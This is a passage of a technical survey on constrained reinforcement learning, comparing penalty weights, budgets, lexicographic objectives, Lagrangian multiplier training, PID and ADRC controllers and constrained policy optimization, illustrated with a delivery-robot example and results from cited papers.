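Penalty weights have been just as awkward to set in reinforcement learning experiments. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an agent to reach a goal in a world with lava, using an algorithm that scores each run relative to others in its group. The effect of a given weight depended on how the algorithm combined the penalty with the reward. When it combined them before scoring, even the smallest weight, 0.01, almost eliminated visits to lava. When it scored them separately and then combined them, visits fell gradually as the weight rose. *MC-CPO* (2026) simulates a tutoring program that is rewarded for the student's engagement. Varying the penalty from 0.05 to 5 made no difference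 in its larger experiments.

### Accountability, and where penalties are the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make it easier to hold designers to account. A budget is a claim about the trained model that other people can check, and if someone raises it, others can see that the requirement has been relaxed. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers might then give a few because doing so makes it slightly more helpful, even though nobody wrote down that trade-off.

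*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, uses a reward that gives the service requirement a weight of 0.6 and two other terms 0.2 each. A building manager can't tell from these weights how often the system will miss the requirement. The constrained version sets an explicit threshold for the average violation.

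This argument supports stating a limit, whichever training method is used. Outsiders would have just as much to check if a company trained with a penalty, published a limit and tested the finished model against it. Constrained training does require the company to state the limit before training starts, which is useful but falls short of full accountability. A limit on an average can also hide uneven behaviour, as it did when the robot used its entire budget on urgent deliveries to one hospital ward.

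The researchers acknowledge that penalties may be better for soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies. They also acknowledge that penalties are simple and often good enough after moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and a model that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data, although penalties don't solve that problem either. The critique also leaves out classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations. This supports a modest rule of using penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements, though designers still have to decide which of the two they have.

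### Specifying how a game character behaves

Constraints can also serve purposes other than safety. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used them to describe how a video-game character should behave. Game designers often know what behaviour they want, such as a character rarely stepping in lava, but not what reward would produce it.

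The researchers first tested penalties in Arena, a small environment where the agent has to reach a goal. They wanted the agent to look at a visible marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
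|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well on the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well |

They then replaced the penalties with constraints. Each cost was 1 at a step where the behaviour occurred and 0 otherwise, so the average cost was the share of steps with that behaviour. A designer could write "at most 1% of steps in lava" as a budget. With other cost functions, designers may first have to train an unconstrained agent to find a realistic range of values. Swapping the 0s and 1s was enough to require the opposite behaviour.

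The agent learned through a self-adjusting weight, or multiplier, for each constraint. A multiplier keeps growing for as long as its constraint fails, which can wreck training if the agent needs a long time to discover the right behaviour. Roy and colleagues therefore made the weights share a fixed total:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

The normalised constraint weights λₖ depend on numbers zₖ, which training adjusts, and a constant a₀. The main reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀ = 1 − Σ λₖ. To test the normalisation, the researchers gave the agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, and then a feasible one for 2.5 million. Training stayed stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing and performance collapsed.

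Normalisation caused a new problem when the agent had five constraints at once. While the agent was still struggling to satisfy them, the constraints took nearly all the weight and left almost none for the main reward. The agent learned to satisfy every constraint but failed at the task. It could have reached the goal only by passing through policies that broke some of the constraints, and training kept pushing it away from those policies.

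The solution was to treat success as a constraint too, by requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. In the most effective version, called a bootstrap constraint, the main reward is multiplied by either its own weight or the success constraint's multiplier, whichever is larger. The agent then learned the task much faster and met all its constraints. The method also worked with four constraints in OpenWorld, a larger environment with uneven ground, buildings and jump-pads, although training took up to 50 million steps.

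The comparison is good evidence that finding suitable penalties takes more training than using constraints, but not that penalties can't work. The 343 penalised agents used about a billion training steps in total, compared with 10 million for a constrained agent with five constraints. But each penalised agent trained for only 3 million steps, and the search tried only seven values per weight, so longer training or a weight between the tested values might have succeeded. The bootstrap constraint also adds a number to the stated objective, and it helps only if some policy can succeed 99% of the time within the other limits.

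### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If it is true, a designer could in principle replace any CMDP with one reward. Csaba Szepesvári objected in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that many problems are easiest to state with several objectives, and that the resulting CMDPs can't in general be reduced to one reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the objection to an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. The best policy may be to forage half the time, which no single reward would require.

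Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. They prove that a reward based only on the latest observation and action, with a discount factor that may vary, can express such a ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four of these come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

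- Completeness means that the ranking compares any two options.
- Transitivity rules out cycles.
- Independence says that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with A as a prize to the same lottery with B in its place.
- Continuity says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom requires that adding the same event to the start of two histories shrink the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that event.

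Bowling and colleagues show that a CMDP can violate independence and continuity, and the delivery robot illustrates both violations. The robot's CMDP ranks every policy within the budget above every policy that exceeds it, and ranks policies within the budget by their reward. "Always slow" therefore ranks above "always fast". Each policy can then be mixed into a lottery that takes the slow route with probability 0.9 and follows the policy otherwise. The lottery with "always slow" always takes the slow route and earns 6. The lottery with "always fast" crosses in 10% of runs, which is within the budget, and earns 6.4. It now ranks above the "always slow" lottery, and this reversal violates independence.

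For continuity, let A be crossing in 20% of runs, B "always slow" and C "always fast". A is better than B, and B is better than C. But a lottery between A and C with even a one-in-a-million chance of C exceeds the budget, so it ranks below B. Without that chance it is simply A, which ranks above B. No lottery is exactly as good as B. (The printed example for continuity in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has a slip, since it treats a history as infeasible that the example for independence needs to be feasible. The conclusion still stands.)

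Critics can use this result to argue that the hypothesis is false as a claim about all goals, since a limit on average harm is an ordinary goal. Defenders can use it to argue that the hypothesis covers every rational goal and that a ranking which violates independence isn't rational. Bowling and colleagues claim neither outright, saying only that the hypothesis holds under their axioms and assumptions.

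The disagreement is then about independence. Haviv's example gives the defenders some support, because under independence a region that the agent can no longer enter couldn't affect its choice. The critics' best case is a regulator who cares about the total number of crossings in a city rather than any particular delivery. Defenders could reply that the regulator should treat a whole year of deliveries as one history and rank years by their crossings. The four older axioms are then enough for a reward to exist, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the robot would need to keep count of its crossings. A limit that applies to every run also avoids the reversal above, because adding a safe option to a lottery never makes an unsafe one acceptable.

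Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, study goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action, a class that includes CMDPs. Some of these goals can't be expressed as a fixed reward, but an algorithm can solve them as a game in which the reward keeps changing in response to the policy. This partly reconciles the two positions, because a designer can keep using ordinary reward-maximising algorithms without believing that one fixed reward describes the goal. As Roy and colleagues point out, the reward hypothesis wouldn't help designers much even if it were true, because the right reward might be too complicated for anyone to write.

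### What a single reward leaves out

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should still rank the better of two imperfect ones higher. By this standard, a single reward can express a combination of several objectives only if the combination is a weighted sum of them. The paper proves that a single reward can't express the goal of maximising one objective while meeting a threshold on another, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

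The robot's policies show why. With a budget of 0.2, a higher p is better up to 0.2. Above that, every policy breaks the limit, and in the version of the constraint that Skalse and Abate study, policies that come closer to meeting it rank higher, so a lower p is better. The expected value of a single reward is a straight line in p, so it can't rise and then fall as this ranking does.

Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Someone might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this with a curved utility function, in which each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward based on the current state and action can apply such a curve to the total return of every possible run, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. The agent would need to know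 how much it had already earned to decide whether a gamble was worth taking.

Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the environment could list the states with no way back and penalise them. But that list depends on the environment's layout, so no single reward works in every environment. Adding constraints wouldn't help if the CMDP's cost function depends only on the state and action, because it would have the same limitation.

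Other researchers state the rule in a formal logic. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a home-care robot rewarded for finishing its tasks quickly. Under separate rules, breakfast should usually follow the shower and medication should follow breakfast. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that obey the rules, but it may stop at one that is only better than similar policies. It also searches only deterministic policies, so it would never find the robot's 20%.

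### Putting safety strictly first

Lexicographic objectives have neither a penalty weight nor a budget. The agent ranks policies by safety and uses reward only to break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that this kind of ranking follows from dropping the continuity axiom while keeping the independence axiom. They assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. The agent then maximises the probability of avoiding that outcome and, among equally safe policies, maximises expected reward.

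Because these lexicographic objectives keep independence, there is always a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point, a guarantee that CMDPs lose. If the slow route is completely safe and the fast route has any chance of injuring someone, the delivery robot always takes the slow route, whether the fast route's reward is 14 or 14 million. A constraint of zero risk would give the same answer here. But if no policy is perfectly safe, as may be true for the Mars rover, no policy satisfies the constraint, while the lexicographic objective still selects the least dangerous one.

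Almost every action carries some risk. If leaving the dock has a tiny chance of causing an injury and staying there has none, a robot that puts safety strictly first will never deliver anything. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice, and that lexicographic problems remain hard to solve. Exact ties in safety are also unlikely when an algorithm estimates risk from a limited number of runs, so reward might hardly ever affect the agent's choice. One algorithm they cite allows each objective some slack, which lets the agent accept slightly less safety for more reward. The designers then have to choose the amount of slack, which serves much the same purpose as the budget d.

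## Lagrangian training: a penalty weight that adjusts itself

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the most common methods for training a policy to stay within a budget turn that budget back into a penalty on cost. Instead of keeping the penalty's weight fixed, the training algorithm raises it while the agent is over budget and lowers it while the agent is under budget.

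### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The weight λ is the multiplier, and the penalised objective is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive and L falls without limit as λ grows. If a policy keeps to its budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the policy's expected reward. The policy whose lowest value of L is highest is therefore the best feasible policy. An algorithm can search for it by alternating two updates:

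policy: change π so as to increase L(π, λ), with λ fixed

multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d))

The policy update is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step. The multiplier update changes λ by the excess over the budget times a step size η. Optimisation researchers call the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable. A dual method finds the best or nearly best policy for each multiplier before changing the multiplier, while a primal-dual method improves the policy only a little between multiplier updates.

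PPO-Lagrangian combines these updates with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. A typical version repeats five steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program records the reward and cost at each step.
2. The program averages the total cost per episode and updates the multiplier. If the budget is 25, the average is 40 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15.
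3. Two further networks, called critics, predict future reward and future cost. Comparing these predictions with what happened shows how much more reward, A_r, and how much more cost, A_c, each action brought than expected.
4. The program combines the two into one score for each action, (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).
5. PPO makes actions with high scores more likely, and the critics learn from the new data.

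Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from causing drastic changes to the policy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rescaling.

Tessler and colleagues use a single critic for the combined reward r − λc, but they update the multiplier λ from measured costs instead of the critic's predictions. The critic learns fastest and the multiplier changes most slowly, so λ is almost constant while the policy adapts to it. Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a feasible policy if the agent can't get stuck above the cost limit while trying to reduce its cost, but they don't prove that this policy is the best feasible one.

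They also trained six simulated robots with PPO, under a limit of 25% on average motor torque. Three robots finished within the limit, and the others finished at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. No fixed weight worked as well across the robots. A weight of 0.1 left the swimming robot at 32.8%, but the same weight cut the "half-cheetah" robot's torque to 13.9% and its reward to slightly below zero. The adjustable multiplier did worse than no penalty on the walking robot. With no penalty, the robot used 24.6% torque and earned a reward of 3,364, whereas with the multiplier it used 25.2% and earned 592.

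### Zero duality gap

For each multiplier, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, because L is at least as large as the reward for any feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes D(λ) smallest. For the delivery robot, L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.2), so

D(λ) = 10 − 0.8λ if λ is at most 4

D(λ) = 6 + 0.2λ if λ is at least 4

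The lowest value is 6.8, at λ = 4. The best feasible policy also earns 6.8, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is zero here.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for any CMDP in which rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The second requirement is known as Slater's condition, and the robot meets it because "always slow" leaves the whole budget of 0.2 unused.

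The proof relies on occupancy measures. The average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, and its reward and cost are the averages of the originals. The best reward under a budget halfway between two others is therefore at least the average of the best rewards under those two. This makes the best reward a concave function of the budget, so the gap is zero when Slater's condition holds. In the problem of choosing a single x to minimise cos(x), averaging two values of x does not generally average their cosines, and the gap at ε = 0.2 is about 0.18.

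A neural network can't represent every policy, so the result holds only approximately. Suppose that, for any policy, the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ by at most ε in total in every state. Paternain and colleagues show that the lowest value of D then falls short of the best unrestricted reward by at most

(B_r + λ_ε B_c) × ε / (1 − γ)

Here B_r and B_c are the largest reward and cost at one step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. If B_r = B_c = 1, λ_ε = 4, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5, compared with a largest possible return of 100. The researchers acknowledge that many networks don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network couldn't make a vehicle pass an obstacle on the left in half of cases and on the right in the rest, because the average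 of those two directions leads straight into the obstacle.

In a test, an agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges, with at most a 1% chance of using the unsafe one. The gap nearly vanished when the program computed the exact best route for every multiplier, and shrank more slowly when the program updated the policy one small step at a time. The gap grew when the policy had to treat larger blocks of the grid as single states, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn the task.

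### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

Paternain and colleagues also claim that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution, but their convergence theorem bounds the value of D at the multiplier that training reaches. That value can be correct even when the policy is not. At λ = 4, as with a fixed penalty of 4, every share of crossings gives the robot the same score, so training with the correct multiplier does not favour 20% over any other share.

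Suppose the robot adopts the best policy for the current multiplier in each round, and takes the fast route in a tie. The multiplier starts at 0. With a step size of 1, it rises by 0.8 after a fast round and falls by 0.2 after a slow one.

| Rounds | Multiplier before each round | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 | Always fast |
| 7 to 10 | 4.8, 4.6, 4.4, 4.2 | Always slow |
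| 11 | 4.0 | Always fast |
| 12 to 15 | 4.8, 4.6, 4.4, 4.2 | Always slow |
| 16 | 4.0 | Always fast |

From round 7 on, training repeats a cycle of four slow rounds and one fast round forever. The average cost over this cycle is exactly 0.2 and the average reward is 6.8, the same as for the best feasible policy. But no round uses that policy, so training ends with a robot that either never crosses or always crosses.

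A smaller step size doesn't help. With η = 0.1, the multiplier stays between 4 and 4.08 once it has settled, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes in the same pattern. (It also takes 51 fast rounds to get there.)

Changing the policy gradually doesn't stop the cycle either. The natural policy gradient, a common update, shifts the log-odds of the fast route, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an amount proportional to 4 − λ each round. When the steps are very small, the policy and the multiplier circle around p = 0.2 and λ = 4 without getting closer, because whenever p reaches 0.2, λ is above or below 4 and p keeps moving.

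The averages are right because the multiplier λ accumulates the excesses. With a step size of 1 and a start at 0, λ is the sum of all the excesses so far, and it never goes above 4.8. After T rounds, the average cost is therefore at most 0.2 + 4.8/T.

This suggests saving the policy from every round and choosing one at random to use, which is what many convergence proofs assume. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the saved policies take up a lot of memory and that the chosen policy may violate the constraints badly. A company that randomly chose one of the five policies in the robot's cycle and installed it permanently would have a one in five chance of getting a robot that always crosses. In a small problem, the designers could instead average the occupancy measures and compute a single policy from the average. They can't get the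 same result by averaging the parameters of neural networks, because the resulting network may not behave like an average of the originals.

### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes this difficulty in full. It has the same four authors as the paper on the duality gap. In its example, an agent must watch two regions, R1 and R2, spending at least a third of its time in each, and otherwise spend as much time as possible in another region, R0. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0.

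The requirements leave at most a third of the time for R0. The agent can reach this maximum by choosing each of its two options with probability 1/2 wherever it is, which divides its time equally among the three places.

The Lagrangian pays the agent 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2, apart from a constant. There are then three kinds of best response, none of which is useful:

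- If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to R0 as often as it can and spends half of its time there. R1 and R2 share the other half, so at least one of them gets a quarter or less.
- If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent goes to that region and never leaves.
- If both multipliers are exactly 1, every step pays the same wherever the agent is, so every policy is a best response.

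The duality gap is zero because, with both multipliers at 1, D is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which equals the greatest share of time that a feasible policy can spend in R0. The best feasible policy is among the best responses, as it always is at the optimal multipliers, but so is the policy of staying in R1 forever. Finding the best feasible policy among them is as hard as the original problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this to be common, because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the best feasible policies all randomise, as the robot's does, at least one deterministic policy must achieve the same Lagrangian value. A zero duality gap is enough to recover the policy only if the best response is unique.

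*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) still makes the stronger claim. It states, citing the 2019 paper, that the Lagrangian approach is certain to reach the optimal policy with unlimited data because CMDPs have zero duality gap. But apart from some random exploration, the paper's own agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so on the robot's problem it would take the same route every time for any given multiplier. The paper's experiments test how quickly an agent adapts when the costs change, and don't depend on the claim.

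### Updating the multipliers during use

The remedy that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose is to stop looking for one final policy. During training, the program draws many values of the multipliers and trains a network that takes both the state and the multipliers as input, so that it learns the best response to each. The multiplier updates begin only when the agent is in use. After every epoch, a fixed number of steps, the agent updates each multiplier:

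λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (1/3 − fᵢ))

Here fᵢ is the share of the last epoch that the agent spent in region i. If the agent has spent too little time in R1, λ₁ rises until the network's actions take it there, and then λ₁ falls. In the simulation, the policy in R1 switched between never staying and always staying, but the agent spent a third of its time there on average.

The long-run averages provably meet every requirement with probability one, and the reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible difference between a step's signal and its required average. The proof assumes Slater's condition, that the network has learned the best responses, and that each epoch's averages are unbiased estimates of the long-run averages. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements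 in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

An ordinary primal-dual method also gets the averages right if it never stops training, but it reacts slowly to changes in the multipliers. In the monitoring problem, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 short runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000, because the agent had to relearn the other behaviour each time. The shortfall kept growing during that delay. The network that takes the multipliers as input has already learned both behaviours, so it can switch without retraining.

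This method gives the delivery robot a simple rule of one crossing in every five deliveries, which is easier to defend after an accident than a random choice. But if the multiplier starts at 0, as in the published algorithm, the robot crosses on its first six deliveries, so the company should start the multiplier at 4.

Like the remaining budget that Sootla and colleagues added to the state, the multiplier gives the agent information about its past costs, but it limits only their long-run average. A limit on the average is acceptable for a patrol that runs for months, but not for a machine that gives one patient a single course of treatment. The agent also needs to measure its costs while in use, which may be impossible if the cost signal came from a simulator.

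### When good rounds cancel bad ones

Many guarantees for constrained learning concern regret, the total amount by which an agent has fallen short over all its episodes. If πₖ is the policy in episode k, there are two ways to add up the violations:

weak regret = Σₖ (J_c(πₖ) − d)

strong regret = Σₖ max(J_c(πₖ) − d, 0)

In the robot's cycle, the fast round adds 0.8 to the weak regret and the four slow rounds subtract 0.2 each, so the total doesn't grow. The strong regret grows by 0.8 in every cycle and reaches 160 after 1,000 rounds. A drone that hits a wall in one episode doesn't undo the damage by flying too cautiously in the next, yet the earlier bounds for primal-dual methods all allowed errors to cancel in this way, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024).

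Cancellation matters a great deal if the agent learns in the real world, where every training episode has consequences, but it doesn't matter if the designers train in a simulator and find another way to extract a good final policy.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) presented an earlier algorithm that avoids cancellation and keeps the strong regret over K episodes to about √K. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means that at most √K/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With a million episodes and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 episodes, or 1%. But the algorithm needs a policy already known to be safe, which it runs repeatedly before it starts to explore, and each policy update takes a lot of computation.

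The 2024 algorithm doesn't need a safe policy in advance, although one must exist. It adds two terms to the Lagrangian, the entropy bonus from the previous section and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. Both have weight τ. The multiplier update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ) λ + η (J_c(π) − d))

with an upper limit on λ as well. These terms give the problem a unique solution and damp the oscillation, so the policy itself converges and not just the average. The strong regret then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, which means that the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. In simple test environments, the strong regret of the version without the two terms kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

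The damping shifts the solution slightly. Updates settle where the excess equals τλ, so with τ = 0.01 the robot crosses in about 24% of runs instead of 20%. Reducing τ to 0.001 lowers this to 20.4% but slows convergence. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Several groups have proved that the last iterate, the policy that training ends with, converges under some version of Lagrangian training. Two papers from 2026 weaken the conditions for convergence or simplify the algorithm.

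*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* adds the same two terms as the 2024 algorithm. It analyses one version that nearly solves the whole problem for each multiplier and another that takes a single policy step per multiplier update. Both versions finish by fixing the multiplier and training the policy with that value.

This last step works because of the entropy bonus. With a bonus of weight 1 and no pull on the multiplier, the robot's best response changes smoothly with λ. Updates with a step size of 1 then settle at λ = 5.39, the weight a designer using a fixed penalty would have had to find by trial and error. If the reward for the fast route rises from 10 to 14, the multiplier moves to 9.39 and the robot still crosses in 20% of runs. A weaker bonus needs smaller steps. At a bonus weight of 0.01, the oscillation returns if the step size is still 1.

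The table gives the number of policy-gradient calculations each method needs to bring both the loss of reward and the constraint violation below ε, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors.

| Method | Calculations | Extra work to halve ε |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Ding and colleagues (2023), one constraint | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per update | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
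| The same, from a well-trained starting policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |
| The same, nearly solving for each multiplier | 1/ε² | 4 times |

(Ding and colleagues also have a faster method, but its rate depends on constants that may be extremely large.)

Most earlier proofs assumed that a run could begin in any state. For a self-driving car, that would mean starting some runs a moment before a collision. Lu and colleagues remove this assumption and allow several constraints. They still require Slater's condition, and their main theorems assume that the program can calculate the value of each action exactly. They extend the results to simple policies in which the logarithms of the action probabilities depend linearly on chosen features, provided those features are accurate to within about ε⁴. No such proof covers the deep networks used in practice. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, a constrained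 choice between two actions much like the robot's, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating while theirs converged.

The other paper, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, combines a multiplier with a penalty on the squared excess. In each round, the policy maximises

J(π) − (β/2) × max(J_c(π) − d + λ/β, 0)²

and the multiplier then rises by β/2 times the excess. With β = 200 and λ = 0, the robot crosses in 22% of runs, the same as with the squared penalty alone. The multiplier then rises to 2, and the next policies cross in 21%, 20.5% and 20.25% of runs, so the error halves each time. The squared term makes 20% a unique best response once the multiplier reaches 4, which the plain Lagrangian couldn't do.

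This objective is harder to train on because the effective penalty at each step depends on the policy's own average cost. The convergence proof assumes a solver that gets closer to the best policy over successive rounds. The researchers provide such a solver for problems with finitely many states and actions, and with it the whole method needs about 1/ε⁶ calculations. They also tested the method with neural networks on simulated robots. This version performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but it has no convergence proof.

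### Borrowing from control engineering

In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel took a more practical approach to the oscillation by treating the multiplier as a controller, like the one that sets a heater's power to keep a room at a given temperature. The standard update adds up all past excesses, which engineers call integral control. It reacts late because a large total takes time to build up and to run down again. The robot's six fast rounds at the start are an example of this delay.

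A PID controller adds two terms. Write e for the current excess, J_c(π) − d:

λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (rate of change of e))

The proportional term, weighted by K_P, responds immediately to the current excess. The derivative term, weighted by K_D, responds to the trend in the cost, so it can raise the multiplier when the cost is rising but still within budget.

For the robot with gradual policy changes, any positive K_P turns the endless circle around p = 0.2 into an inward spiral, provided the steps are small. If the robot adopted an exact best response in every round, no choice of weights would hold it at 20%. All policies tie at λ = 4, but at any other λ the only best response is one of the two extremes. PID control therefore depends on the policy changing gradually. Müller and colleagues noted in 2023 that the method had worked in experiments but had no theoretical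 guarantees.

Zhang and colleagues argue that PID control is too sensitive to its three weights, and replace it with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method that Jingqing Han introduced in the 1990s. First, they use a target cost that begins at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the budget d. The multiplier then doesn't have to rise sharply early in training, but the agent is allowed to exceed its budget for a while. Second, they add an observer, a small calculation that estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or changes in the policy, so that the multiplier can compensate.

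The observer's equations reduce to a multiplier that again depends on the gap between cost and target, the sum of past gaps and the rate of change. ADRC is thus close to a PID controller with a moving target and linked weights. The researchers prove that it estimates disturbances more accurately and reacts with less delay than integral control, but they do not compare it with PID, the stronger alternative.

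The tests of ADRC used OmniSafe, a library of constrained learning algorithms, and four standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3). The tasks included CarPush, in which a simulated car pushes an object, and RacecarGoal, in which it drives to a goal. The baselines were the standard multiplier and PID. The table shows the share of training in which the cost was over the limit.

| Task and algorithm | Standard multiplier | PID | ADRC |
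|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| CarPush, DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC has the lowest figure in every row, although some differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Its figures are 3% to 42% lower than PID's.

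The reductions claimed in the abstract are larger, at up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match one setting in a separate test of PPO on RacecarGoal, where the researchers tried three values of one of ADRC's own weights. The violation rate was 20% at the best value, 33% at the next and 70% at the worst, compared with 79% for PID. A designer who picked the worst value would have gained little over PID, so ADRC still needs tuning.

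In the same setting, removing the moving target from the method raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, so much of the improvement came from tightening the budget gradually. A designer could also make that change to a PID controller.

Most of these figures describe behaviour during training. The results for finished policies come from a simulated swimmer, where ADRC cut the violation rate from 28% to 14% with PPO and from 38% to 12% with TRPO. Average cost also fell in both cases. Reward rose by about a quarter with TRPO and fell slightly with PPO.

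## Trust-region training and the benchmark comparisons

In Lagrangian training, the multiplier carries over between updates, so an agent can exceed its budget until the multiplier rises enough to prevent this. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead calculates a new weight on cost at every update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first general-purpose method to guarantee that every policy during training, not just the last, comes close to meeting its constraints.

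### One CPO update

Ideally, each update would choose the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the budget and lie close to the current policy πₖ. But the program has data only from πₖ, and it can't measure what another policy would cost without running it. CPO therefore uses surrogates, which are estimates of the new policy's reward and cost that need only the current policy's data:

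maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ]

subject to J_c(πₖ) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

As before, A_r and A_c are the extra reward and cost of an action compared with the average under πₖ. These formulas use actions from the new policy but states that the old policy visits. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, notes that the surrogates have the same value and slope as the true quantities at πₖ. They are therefore accurate for small policy changes and less reliable for large ones.

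The last condition keeps each policy change small. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, as the average of ln(π(a|s)/πₖ(a|s)) over the new policy's actions. The policies within the limit δ form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, a delivery robot that crosses the corridor in 10% of runs can move to about 14.5% in one update.

Solving this problem exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters would take too much computation. Achiam and colleagues therefore replace the surrogates with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes:

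maximise gᵀx

subject to e + bᵀx ≤ 0

and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b contain the rates at which reward and cost change with each parameter, e is the current excess J_c(πₖ) − d, and the matrix H describes how quickly the action probabilities change with the parameters. The solution is

x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / κ

where λ is the multiplier and κ sets the length of the step. With a single constraint, exact formulas give both numbers.

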